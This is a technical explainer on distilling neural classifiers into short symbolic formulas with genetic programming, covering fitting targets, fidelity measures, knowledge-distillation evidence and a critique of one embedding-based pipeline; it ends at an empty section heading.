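# Distilling neural classifiers into sparse symbolic formulas: fidelity, complexity and what the formulas explain

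## Embeddings, logits and formulas found by genetic programming

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as sentences or photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers of text and images work in two stages. A large network called an encoder turns the input into a long list of numbers, and a much smaller scoring step turns that list into one score per class. The scoring step can have thousands of weights, which a person can hardly make sense of, so researchers have tried to replace it with short algebraic formulas. They find these formulas by symbolic regression, which searches for both the form of an equation and its constants. The search usually uses genetic programming, which improves a population of candidate formulas by selection, recombination and random change.

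A formula that replaces the scoring step can be fitted either to a trained network's scores or directly to the correct answers. The resulting equations look alike, but they support different conclusions.

### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a classifier has to label this invented film review as positive or negative: "A triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry." Its encoder might be ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* and trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). ModernBERT splits the review into tokens, puts a special marker in front, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using information from the other tokens.

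*From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) applies genetic programming to this setting. The researchers keep only the final layer's list of 768 numbers for the opening marker, which stands for the whole text. This list is called an embedding, and its numbers are coordinates, written d1 to d768. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the researchers fit a classifier on top. They also rescale each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training texts, which matters when a formula includes division.

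The scoring step gives each class a raw score, its logit. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the logit z of class c is a weighted sum of all the coordinates plus a constant:

z_c = w_c,1 × d1 + w_c,2 × d2 + … + w_c,768 × d768 + b_c

That makes 769 fitted numbers per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the review gets a logit of 1.1 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, so the classifier fails to detect the joke and wrongly outputs "positive". The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 11.1 and 10.4 would give the same ones.

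A symbolic classifier keeps the softmax but computes each logit with a formula instead of a weighted sum. The logit for "positive" might be d12 × d407 + 0.5, where d12 and d407 are coordinates of the embedding, and "negative" would have its own formula. Khorshidi and colleagues build their formulas from coordinates, constants and the four arithmetic operations.

### What the formula is fitted to

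A global surrogate is one simple model meant to stand in for another model over its whole input range. (A local surrogate, by contrast, imitates the other model only in the neighbourhood of a single input.) The model that the surrogate copies is the teacher. Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), write the aim as an optimisation problem. Given a teacher f, find the formula g, within some class of readable formulas, that minimises

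∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx

over all inputs x. The correct answers appear nowhere in this expression. A formula that minimises it reproduces the teacher's errors along with everything else.

In practice, a researcher has a finite set of inputs and must choose which number or label to attach to each. If the classifier above is the teacher, the choices for the paint-drying review are as follows.

| Fitting target | Value for this review |
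|---|---|
| True label | negative |
| Teacher's label | positive |
| Teacher's logits | positive 1.1, negative 0.4 |

Khorshidi and colleagues call their formulas surrogates, but they fit them to true labels rather than to the outputs of a trained scoring network. Their search minimises cross-entropy, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formulas give to the correct class. If the correct class is "negative" and the formulas give it a probability of 0.33, the loss is about 1.1. High accuracy in such an experiment shows that a formula over the frozen embedding can do the task, but not how any particular network does it.

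Fitting a model to the teacher's labels produces a coarse copy, because a label doesn't distinguish a near tie between classes from a confident prediction. Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees this way in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They measured accuracy, the share of test cases a tree gets right, separately from fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the network. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) notes that many earlier attempts used only the predicted labels, although the teacher's full set of probabilities can give much better results.

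The teacher's logits carry the most detail. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, give the example of a teacher with logits of 10, 20 and 30 for three classes. The softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999, and a student fitted to those will fit the last and neglect the others. A student fitted to the logits with squared error must match all three. They add that logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities, so the softmax also removes the difference between how the teacher scores two such inputs.

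Whether a student should reproduce all of that is less clear. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and then fit the student to the softened probabilities. With student logits z, teacher logits v, and corresponding probabilities q and p, the slope of the student's loss with respect to one logit is (q_i − p_i)/T. For large T, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits for each input also average zero, the slope over N classes becomes approximately

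(z_i − v_i) / (N × T²)

which is the slope of a squared error between logits, up to a constant factor. So matching logits is the high-temperature limit of matching probabilities. At lower temperatures the very negative logits count for less, and that may be an advantage, since the teacher's own training barely constrained them and they could be mostly noise. In a test on handwritten digits, students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. A formula with a dozen terms is a far smaller student than that. The result doesn't settle what is best for formulas, because Hinton and colleagues tested only networks, but it is a reason not to assume that raw logits are always the best target.

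### Genetic programming on a small example

Genetic programming stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and coordinates or constants at the leaves. The formula d1 × 3 is a tree of three nodes, with the multiplication sign above d1 and 3. The number of nodes is the most common measure of a formula's complexity.

A toy problem has four inputs, each with two coordinates, d1 and d2. The targets, which could be a teacher's logits, equal 2 × d1 × d2 + 0.5, and the search has to find this formula from the coordinates and targets alone.

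| Input | d1 | d2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −3.5 |

The search begins with a population of random formulas. PySR, an open-source program that Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, starts by default with 40 populations of 1,000 three-node formulas each. Three formulas are enough for this example: d1 + d2, d1 × 3 and d2 − 1.

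Each formula then gets a fitness, a number that measures how well it does. If fitness is mean squared error, where lower is better, the three formulas score 6.25, 5.75 and 11.75.

To choose a parent, PySR draws 12 formulas at random and selects the fittest with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it drops that formula and tries the next fittest in the same way. This gives mediocre formulas some chance of becoming parents, which is useful because a bad formula may contain a good part.

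Crossover builds a new formula from two parents by moving a piece of one tree into a copy of the other. If the leaf d2 from d1 + d2 replaces the 3 in d1 × 3, the child is d1 × d2, and the error falls to 2.75. Mutation changes a single tree at random, such as by swapping an operator, slightly changing a constant, deleting a branch or inserting a node. If a mutation multiplies the child by 1.4, the formula becomes 1.4 × d1 × d2, and the error falls to 1.15.

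The formula now has the right shape except for a missing constant term, but the 1.4 is wrong, and random changes would take a long time to correct it. PySR therefore occasionally pauses the evolution to fit the constants. It keeps the formula's shape fixed and adjusts the numbers with BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the slope of the error to reduce it. This changes 1.4 to 2 and cuts the error to 0.25. A later mutation adds a constant, and another round of fitting gives 2 × d1 × d2 + 0.5, with an error of zero.

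When PySR adds a new formula to the population, it removes the oldest one rather than the worst, which slows the population's convergence on one early success. It simplifies formulas algebraically only occasionally, because evolution reaches some useful formulas by way of redundant ones. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y. There is no agreed mix of operations. PySR uses crossover for about 1% of its steps, while Khorshidi and colleagues use it for 84%.

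Left alone, trees tend to grow, since extra nodes can nearly always shave a little off the error. The traditional remedy is a size penalty:

loss = prediction error + penalty × number of nodes

In the toy problem, a penalty of 0.05 per node favours the exact seven-node formula, which scores 0.35, over the five-node 2 × d1 × d2, which scores 0.50 (lower is better). At 0.2 per node the order reverses, with scores of 1.40 and 1.25. Neither penalty is the correct one. PySR avoids part of this choice by penalising formula sizes that have recently been common in the population, so the search keeps working on short and long formulas at once. It returns the most accurate formula found at each size. The Pareto front is the set that remains after removing every formula that a simpler one matches or beats in accuracy.

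| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | 5.25 |
| 3 | d1 × d2 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2 × d1 × d2 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2 × d1 × d2 + 0.5 | 0 |

A person, or a rule fixed in advance, still has to pick a row. The front contains only the formulas that one random search found. With 768 coordinates instead of two, there may well be a better formula of the same size that no run has found.

### Division near zero

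Crossover and mutation can put any subtree under any operator, so sooner or later a formula divides by zero. The common fix is protected division. John Koza's version, used in early genetic programming, returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

Returning 1 when the denominator is exactly zero keeps the program running, but it does nothing about denominators close to zero. If a logit is d1 ÷ d2 and d1 is 1, the logit is 2 at d2 = 0.5, 100 at d2 = 0.01 and −100 at d2 = −0.01. A tiny shift in d2 can therefore turn near certainty for a class into near certainty against it. Rescaled embedding coordinates are prone to this problem because they centre on zero. If a coordinate follows a bell curve, about 8% of inputs fall within 0.1 of zero.

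Selection makes the problem worse because it doesn't penalise a formula whose spike falls between training points, and it favours one whose spike happens to hit an awkward training point. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) reports that the resulting formulas fit the training data well but generalise poorly. Dick ran genetic programming 100 times to find the function x1 to the power x2 from 20 sample points. With ordinary division and logarithms, 82 runs failed to find a meaningful solution on the wider test grid, and protected versions of these operators did not handle the problem properly either. Several runs found a formula that was perfect everywhere except at x1 = 0, where it is undefined and there was no training point.

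Dick instead calculates the range of every subtree from the known range of each input, and rejects any division whose denominator could be zero. The resulting formulas generalised better. This would be very restrictive for embeddings, though, because every coordinate's range includes zero, so no formula could divide by a bare coordinate. Another option is the analytic quotient, which replaces a ÷ b with a ÷ √(1 + b²) and so never exceeds a in size. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) adopts it on the grounds that it helps generalisation, whereas protected division does not. Khorshidi and colleagues use protected division.

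### History

In the late 1980s, researchers began extracting if-then rules from trained networks to make them readable. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN grew a decision tree of at most 15 internal nodes using only the labels a network gave to inputs, and it generated extra inputs where it needed them. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases and were more accurate than trees grown directly from the true labels. Other researchers trained small models for speed. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces this work to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. Ba and Caruana later trained shallow networks on the logits of deep ones. Hinton and colleagues cut a small digit classifier's test errors from 146 to 74 by adding the teacher's softened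 probabilities as a target; the teacher itself made 67 errors. These small models were still networks and were no easier to read than their teachers.

Alaa and van der Schaar joined the two lines in 2019 with the symbolic metamodel, a formula fitted to a teacher's numerical outputs. They avoided genetic programming by using Meijer G-functions, which become exponentials, logarithms and many other functions as their parameters change, so gradient descent could fit the formula. They intended the method for models with few to moderately many features whose physical meaning matters, such as age and blood pressure, unlike the 768 unnamed coordinates of an embedding. In *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023) objected that the method cannot represent even the product of three features, and that the fitted parameters almost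 never produce a recognisable function. They returned to genetic programming to find the formula's shape and kept gradient descent to fit its parameters. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) released *SymTorch*, a package that records the inputs and outputs of any chosen part of a network, passes them to PySR, and can run the resulting formula in place of that part.

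## What fidelity measures and what it can show

Once a search has returned a formula, checking its fidelity to the teacher requires a set of test inputs and both models' outputs for them, but no true labels. Different ways of comparing the outputs can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders.

### Centring the logits

Some of what the logits contain has no effect on the prediction, and it should go before any comparison. Since the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, adding the same number k to all of them changes nothing. In the formula, exp(k) cancels:

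exp(z_c + k) / Σ_j exp(z_j + k) = [exp(k) × exp(z_c)] / [exp(k) × Σ_j exp(z_j)] = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a teacher gives three classes logits of 2, 0 and −1, and a surrogate gives them 7, 5 and 4. The probabilities are identical, yet every logit is off by 5. Centring removes this offset by subtracting, for each input, the mean of its logits over the classes. Both lists then become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33.

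The number k can differ from input to input, so a term such as d3 × d9 that appears in all of a teacher's logits never changes a prediction. Tan and colleagues fit a separate formula to each output, so with raw logits as targets, every formula would use nodes to reproduce that term.

This shared part also seems to come mostly from the network's random initialization. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) points out that the gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so training pushes some logits up and others down by the same total amount and leaves their mean where it began. The mean was close to zero for several image networks, but that result is an average over 6,000 random seeds, and the mean for any single network could still be some way from zero.

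### Four measures

Label agreement is the measure that Craven and Shavlik used for their trees. Over n test inputs, it is

agreement = (1/n) × Σ_i [teacher's top class for input i = surrogate's top class for input i]

The bracket counts as 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't.

R-squared, or R², compares the logits themselves. For one class, with centred teacher logits v and surrogate logits z,

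R² = 1 − Σ_i (v_i − z_i)² / Σ_i (v_i − v̄)²

where v̄ is the teacher's mean logit for that class over the test inputs. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that outputs v̄ every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the teacher's probabilities p with the surrogate's probabilities q:

KL = (1/n) × Σ_i Σ_c p_i,c × log(p_i,c / q_i,c)

The KL divergence is zero for a perfect copy and has no upper limit. Very unlikely classes hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect a student fitted to probabilities. Hinton and colleagues give the example of one handwritten 2 with a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 with these values reversed. A surrogate that swapped the two values would get two logits wrong by 6.9 each, but its KL divergence for that input would be only about 0.000007.

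Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, compares gradients instead. The gradient of a logit is the list of its slopes with respect to the input coordinates. Wetzel scales the teacher's gradient and the surrogate's to length 1 and takes the squared distance between the results, g and h:

|g − h|² = 2 − 2 × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the gradients. For example, scaling the gradients (3, 4) and (8, 6) to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.08. Because the scaling removes the gradients' lengths, a surrogate that computes the right quantity on a stretched or bent scale still gets a perfect score. Wetzel proves that, under certain conditions, only such surrogates get a perfect score.

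This test is hard to pass with embeddings because a formula has zero slope along every coordinate it doesn't contain. If a teacher's logit depends equally on all 768 coordinates, the gradient of a formula that uses ten of them cannot have a cosine similarity above √(10/768), or about 0.11, with the teacher's gradient, however well the formula's outputs match the teacher's.

### Two surrogates, two rankings

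For a classifier with two classes, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative" is enough to describe the output on each input. The classifier outputs "positive" when this difference is above zero. Any constant shared by both logits cancels in the subtraction, so the logits don't need to be centred.

| Input | Teacher | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
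| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −3 | −3.1 | −0.75 |

The teacher's values have a mean of 0.6, and their squared distances from it add up to 27.28. Surrogate A's squared errors add up to 0.21, so its R² is 1 − 0.21/27.28, or 0.99. But A puts both near ties on the wrong side of zero. Surrogate B always outputs a quarter of the teacher's value. Its squared errors add up to 16.36, but it gets every label right.

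| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 60% | 100% |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0.005 | 0.13 |

If B is a quarter of the teacher everywhere, its gradients also point in exactly the same direction as the teacher's. (A's gradients could point anywhere, since five outputs don't determine them.)

B is the better surrogate for finding out what quantity the teacher computes, because multiplying it by 4 makes it exact, but A is better for anyone who relies on the probabilities. For input 1, the teacher and A both give "positive" a probability of 98%, while B gives it 73%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's rankings and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its 80% predictions don't come true about 80% of the time.

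Some researchers deliberately remove differences of scale. *CARE* (2026), a method for training image classifiers, subtracts the mean from each input's logits and divides by their standard deviation before computing KL. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that a student trained this way had logits with a variance of 0.48, against 3.78 for an ordinary student, and still matched its teacher well after standardisation. Standardising makes sense if only the relative pattern of the logits matters, but a surrogate could then be far too confident or far too cautious without losing any fidelity. With two classes, standardisation turns every pair of logits into 1 and −1, so only the label is left.

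### What accuracy leaves open

A surrogate can be about as accurate as its teacher without being a good copy of it. Suppose the teacher classifies a fraction a of the test cases correctly and the surrogate a fraction b. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − b| of the cases, so they agree on at most 1 − |a − b|. Their errors together cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the cases. On the rest, both are right, so they agree on at least a + b − 1 of the cases.

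| Teacher's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| 95% | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |

Two models with 95% accuracy may thus differ on one case in ten, and two with 70% accuracy on six in ten.

High agreement doesn't prove copying either. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model necessarily agrees with the 95% model more often than the 55% model does, although none is a copy of another. As a control, they distil another student in the same way from a different teacher and count how often it agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student, the first student's agreement comes from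 being good at the task.

A formula can also have high fidelity but poor accuracy if the network it copies is inaccurate. In *Learning outside the Black-Box*, Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020) fitted short sums of Meijer G-functions to a small network that predicted the quality of red wines. On wines held back from training, the formulas had an average R² of 0.96 against the network's predictions, but both the formulas and the network had an R² of only 0.18 against the true ratings.

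### Students that are as accurate as their teachers but differ from them

Most of the evidence on how far accuracy and fidelity diverge comes from students that are neural networks. The newest study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), found fairly close copying among classifiers that decide whether a spray of particles in a collider came from a top quark. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar distilled six teachers into five students of about 200,000 parameters each, and also trained the same students without a teacher. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from teacher to student in all 30 pairings, by more than half on average. The distilled students also repeated more of their teachers' false alarms, including ones that only their own teacher made. However, all five students of the weakest teacher outperformed it, so the copying was not exact.

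The most relevant result for formulas is that distillation no longer brought one type of student closer to its teacher when Agarwal and colleagues shrank it to about 1,000 parameters. Another type, with about 2,000 parameters, still moved a little closer. A short formula has far fewer constants than either student. Its form can be chosen during fitting, while a network's is fixed, but close copying by students with 200,000 parameters is little evidence of what a formula can do.

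Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) distilled image classifiers with about 95.3% accuracy into students with about 95%. Students agreed with their teachers between 95.3% and 95.5% of the time for all eight combinations of teacher, student and method, whether or not distillation had made the student more accurate. With these accuracies, agreement could be anywhere from about 90% to almost 100%. It's hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to distillation without knowing how often students trained alone agree with the teacher.

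Yaşar's results also show that a KL figure is hard to interpret without its temperature. At a temperature of 1, students trained on the teacher's internal features were closer to the teacher (KL of 0.14 to 0.19) than students trained on its logits (0.21 to 0.28). At a temperature of 4, the students trained on logits were closer for two of the four teacher-student pairs.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) did include controls, and covered more than 4,000 trained networks. In the main experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. On photographs of house numbers, students trained mostly on the teacher's probabilities disagreed with the teacher on 4.2% of test cases, and networks trained independently disagreed on 4.5%. A third group, trained partly on an uninformative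 "teacher" that gave every class the same probability, also disagreed with the real teacher on 4.2%. This group matched the real students on label agreement, but its probabilities were further from the teacher's. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL that measures each model's distance from the average of the two) from the teacher was 0.053, compared with 0.022 for the real students.

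Distillation had a larger effect when the teacher fitted its own training data less closely. With one such teacher, on a harder image task, it cut disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. Much of the gain was on cases the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than on cases it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because students pick up their teachers' errors, but copying those errors is desirable in a surrogate meant to explain the teacher.

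A student may fail to match its teacher even when a perfect match is known to be possible. Stanton and colleagues trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teacher, so the teacher's own weights would have given 100% agreement. On a test with 100 classes of photographs, the students agreed with the teacher on only 77% of cases. Training for 5,000 passes through the data, many more than usual, raised agreement on the training images to just 83%. But when the student's starting weights were a mixture with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student therefore had enough capacity to match the teacher, but training had failed to find the solution. Similarly, a formula's low fidelity doesn't show that no better formula exists, because genetic programming can miss one.

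### The choice of test points

Every figure so far is an average over a set of test inputs, and a different set can change it greatly. In the example above, surrogate A agrees with the teacher on all three clear cases, where its R² is above 0.99, but on neither of the two near ties, where its R² is −1.25.

The same thing happens with real data. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their test cases by the probability the teacher gave to the correct class. In the group where the teacher was most confident, even students trained without the teacher agreed with it. The effect of distillation appeared in the other groups. Any competent model will therefore show high agreement on a test set full of easy cases, whether or not it was distilled from the teacher.

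The inputs used for fitting are also a poor test of fidelity. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, which added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data, the student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the images it was fitted to but on fewer than 80% of the test images. Fidelity should at least be measured on held-out inputs, and even then the result supports claims only about inputs of the same kind. For example, Tan and colleagues test formulas that imitate a network around a single input on held-out points from the same neighbourhood, so a low KL there does not measure how well the formulas match the network over the rest of the input range.

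Testing on held-out data can also fail to reveal that a surrogate relies on the wrong coordinates. Suppose the teacher's output is d1 and the surrogate's is d2, and the two are equal in every real embedding. On held-out texts, R² is 1 and agreement is 100%. If a researcher instead draws d1 and d2 at random, independently and with the same spread around zero, R² falls to −1 and agreement to 50%. The random points reveal the difference, but perhaps no text would ever produce such an embedding. The difference does not affect the claim that the formula predicts what the teacher will do with film reviews, but it does refute the claim that the teacher uses d2.

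Shifted data, meaning real inputs from a different source than the training data, are a compromise because they may break some coincidences that held in training but could still occur. *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* measures fidelity on several such datasets and finds that training a student to match the teacher's gradients is likely to improve fidelity, though the student still doesn't match the teacher perfectly. This test is especially important for formulas because they can fail badly outside the range they were fitted on.

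The number of test points also matters when a formula contains a division. Suppose that for one input in 1,000 the denominator comes close to zero, and the surrogate outputs −100 where the teacher outputs 0.2. On 1,000 test inputs, that case lowers label agreement by only 0.1 percentage points. It adds about 0.05 to the KL, ten times surrogate A's score. If the teacher's outputs are as spread out as in the example, it also pushes R² below zero, even if the other 999 outputs match the teacher's exactly. A test set of 200 inputs would include no such input about four times in five.

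## How formulas are evolved over text and image embeddings

All of these measures require a teacher. Following the pipeline of Khorshidi and colleagues from the raw text or image to the final probabilities helps show whether their formulas have one. The pipeline combines two of the same researchers' earlier methods. One divides a long list of features into groups, and the other evolves a separate population of formulas for each group. Their papers on these methods differ from the embedding study in several details, some of which affect what the final formulas are.

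### From inputs to coordinates

The embedding study uses five data sets and three frozen encoders: ModernBERT for text, DINOv2 for images, and SigLIP for image-caption pairs.

| Data set | Task | Classes | Training inputs | Encoder | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 67,349 | ModernBERT | 768 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Topic of a post | 20 | 10,183 | ModernBERT | 768 |
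| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 54,000 | DINOv2 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects in small photographs | 10 | 45,000 | DINOv2 | 1,024 |
| MS COCO 2017 | Does the caption match the image? | 2 | 1,064,580 | SigLIP | 1,152 |

Khorshidi and colleagues standardise the ModernBERT and DINOv2 coordinates but treat SigLIP differently. SigLIP turns the image and the caption into separate unit-length vectors of 1,152 numbers. The researchers average neighbouring numbers in pairs, which reduces each vector to 576 numbers, and then join the two vectors.

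A standardised coordinate has a typical size of 1, while a coordinate of a SigLIP vector, which has 1,152 numbers and is scaled to length 1, has a typical size of about 0.03. The search draws constants from the range −10 to 10 in both cases, so when a formula adds a constant to a SigLIP coordinate, the constant will usually be much larger.

Averaging neighbouring numbers also discards the information needed to calculate the exact dot product of the image and caption vectors, which is the sum of each image number multiplied by the corresponding caption number. The dot product is useful because SigLIP bases its own score for how well a caption fits an image on it.

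### Dividing the coordinates into groups

The more coordinates a search can use, the more formulas it has to consider. Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Feature Partitioning for Multi-View Ensemble Learning*, introduced the method that splits them up. It fills one group at a time, always adding the coordinate f with the highest score:

score(f) = |R(f, Y)| + I(f; Y) − mean of I(s; f) + mean of I(s; f | Y)

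Here Y is the true label, R is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and the means run over the coordinates s already in the group. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The third term penalises a coordinate that repeats information already in the group. The last term rewards a coordinate that shares information with the group once the label is known, which can happen when two coordinates predict the label only together.

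Suppose candidate A scores 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60, where the first term is its correlation with the label and the subtracted term is its overlap with the group. Candidate B correlates slightly less with the label but overlaps much less with the group. It scores 0.45 + 0.18 − 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.67, so the method adds B.

A group stops growing when it meets three conditions. It must contain at least a preset number of coordinates, have the same entropy (a measure of how varied the data are) as the whole embedding, and still have the same entropy as the whole when both are combined with the labels. The last two conditions are meant to ensure that every group preserves the embedding's information, but they may be easier to meet than they sound. If entropy is calculated by counting distinct rows in the training data, it reaches its maximum once no two texts have the same values. A group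 that distinguishes all the training texts then meets both conditions, whether or not any short formula over it predicts their labels.

After finishing a group, the method randomly removes a fraction r of that group's coordinates from the pool for later groups. Groups can therefore overlap unless r is 1. The 2024 tests used r = 0.6, and on a data set of spoken letters, about 31 features appeared in all five groups.

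For embeddings, Khorshidi and colleagues describe the groups as disjoint but set r to 0.2. They also give each group a "budget" of a tenth of the coordinates, about 77 of ModernBERT's 768. The group sizes they report match neither setting.

| Data set | Coordinates | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 768 | 178, 195, 201, 194 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 768 | 233, 264, 271 |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 220, 251, 262, 291 |
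| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 181, 190, 199, 220, 234 |
| MS COCO 2017 | 1,152 | 254, 282, 293, 323 |

Every row adds up to the full embedding (for SST-2, 178 + 195 + 201 + 194 = 768). Each group holds 18% to 35% of the coordinates, although the text says the selected totals are close to a tenth. A tenth would make sense as a minimum, which is what the corresponding setting was in 2024.

An r of 0.2 does not fit the reported group sizes. At that value, the four SST-2 groups would have removed only 155 coordinates from the pool. Because the procedure runs until the pool is empty, it would have built many more groups, with a lot of overlap. The reported sizes match an r of 1, so most likely each coordinate went into exactly one group, none was dropped, and this step does not make the embedding smaller.

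Grouping limits what the formulas can express, because only coordinates in the same group can multiply or divide each other. With the SST-2 groups, about three quarters of the 294,528 possible pairs of coordinates are in different groups. The toy formula 2 × d1 × d2 + 0.5 could not be expressed if d1 and d2 were in different groups. This could be a serious handicap for caption matching, where the obvious approach is to multiply image numbers by caption numbers. The last term of the score should keep some useful pairs together, but this isn't guaranteed.

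### One population for each group

Each group gets its own population of 30 individuals. An individual here is a set of ten expression trees rather than a single formula, and its trees can use only the coordinates of that group. Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-population Ensemble Genetic Programming via Cooperative Coevolution and Multi-view Learning for Classification*, explain how an individual turns its trees into class scores. With g_k as the output of tree k, the logit for class c is

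Z_c = w_1,c × g_1 + … + w_10,c × g_10 + b_c

This is a linear probe on ten evolved features. Evolution supplies the trees, and gradient descent fits the weights and the constants b_c to the true labels. The paper prints the weights without a class index, but they must have one. Otherwise the logits would differ between classes only by the constants b_c, and every input would get the same probabilities. Having separate weights for each class also lets ten trees distinguish 20 newsgroup topics.

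The softmax of these logits gives the individual's own probabilities. Its isolated fitness is the cross-entropy of these probabilities against the true labels, which measures how well the individual classifies using its group alone.

The finished classifier will use all the groups, though, so the algorithm also forms teams with one individual from each population. A team's probability for class c is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities:

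P_c = w_1,c × P_1,c + w_2,c × P_2,c + …

COBYLA, a gradient-free optimiser, sets these weights to minimise the squared error against the true labels. The ensemble's fitness is the cross-entropy of the result.

Four populations of 30 allow 810,000 possible teams, so testing every one would be far too slow. *Enhancing Classification Through Multi-view Synthesis in Multi-Population Ensemble Genetic Programming* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2024) tests an earlier version of the algorithm with two populations. This version pairs each individual only with the one in the same position in the other population.

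The two kinds of fitness often favour different individuals. An individual that is mediocre on its own may correct its teammates' mistakes, and in the 2024 tests the members of the best team were very rarely both the best in their populations. The algorithm therefore has two elite fractions, the shares of the population that survive unchanged into the next generation. One preserves the individuals with the best isolated fitness, and the other preserves members of the best teams. With the embedding study's settings, the first keeps about one individual out of 30 and the second about three.

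The algorithm chooses parents for crossover similarly, comparing candidates by ensemble fitness with a probability of 0.75 and by isolated fitness otherwise. Both parents always come from the same population, so the populations never exchange trees and influence each other only through the team scores.

| Setting in the embedding study | Value |
|---|---|
| Independent runs per data set | 30 |
| Individuals per population | 30 |
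| Maximum generations | 150 |
| Generations without progress before stopping | 30 |
| Trees per individual | 10 |
| Maximum tree depth | 10 |
| Crossover, mutation, plain copying | 84%, 14%, 2% |
| Elite fraction, isolated fitness | 3.3% |
| Elite fraction, ensemble fitness | 10% |

With four groups, the search holds 120 individuals, or up to 1,200 trees, at a time, and it must fit weights for every individual. The researchers run the search 30 times from scratch and keep one run per data set, using a rule that weighs accuracy against formula size.

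There is some evidence that separate populations help. In the 2024 tests, on four data sets of sensor readings and gene activity, two populations did better than a single one that could use all the features. On the gas-sensor data, for example, test cross-entropy was 0.026 with two populations and 0.054 with one. The comparison was fairly even, because each individual could have at most five trees in the two-population version and ten in the single-population version, so a pair had the same limit as a single individual.

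The 2025 tests covered eight data sets. With the elite fractions and selection probability that the embedding study later adopted, two populations had a lower cross-entropy than one on six data sets and tied on the other two. This time, however, individuals had up to ten trees in both versions, so a team could have twice as many trees as the single-population classifier, and some of the advantage may come from the extra trees. None of the tests used embeddings. The multi-population configurations in 2025 all divided the features with the 2024 method, so they don't show that this method beats a random division.

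### Adding logits or mixing probabilities

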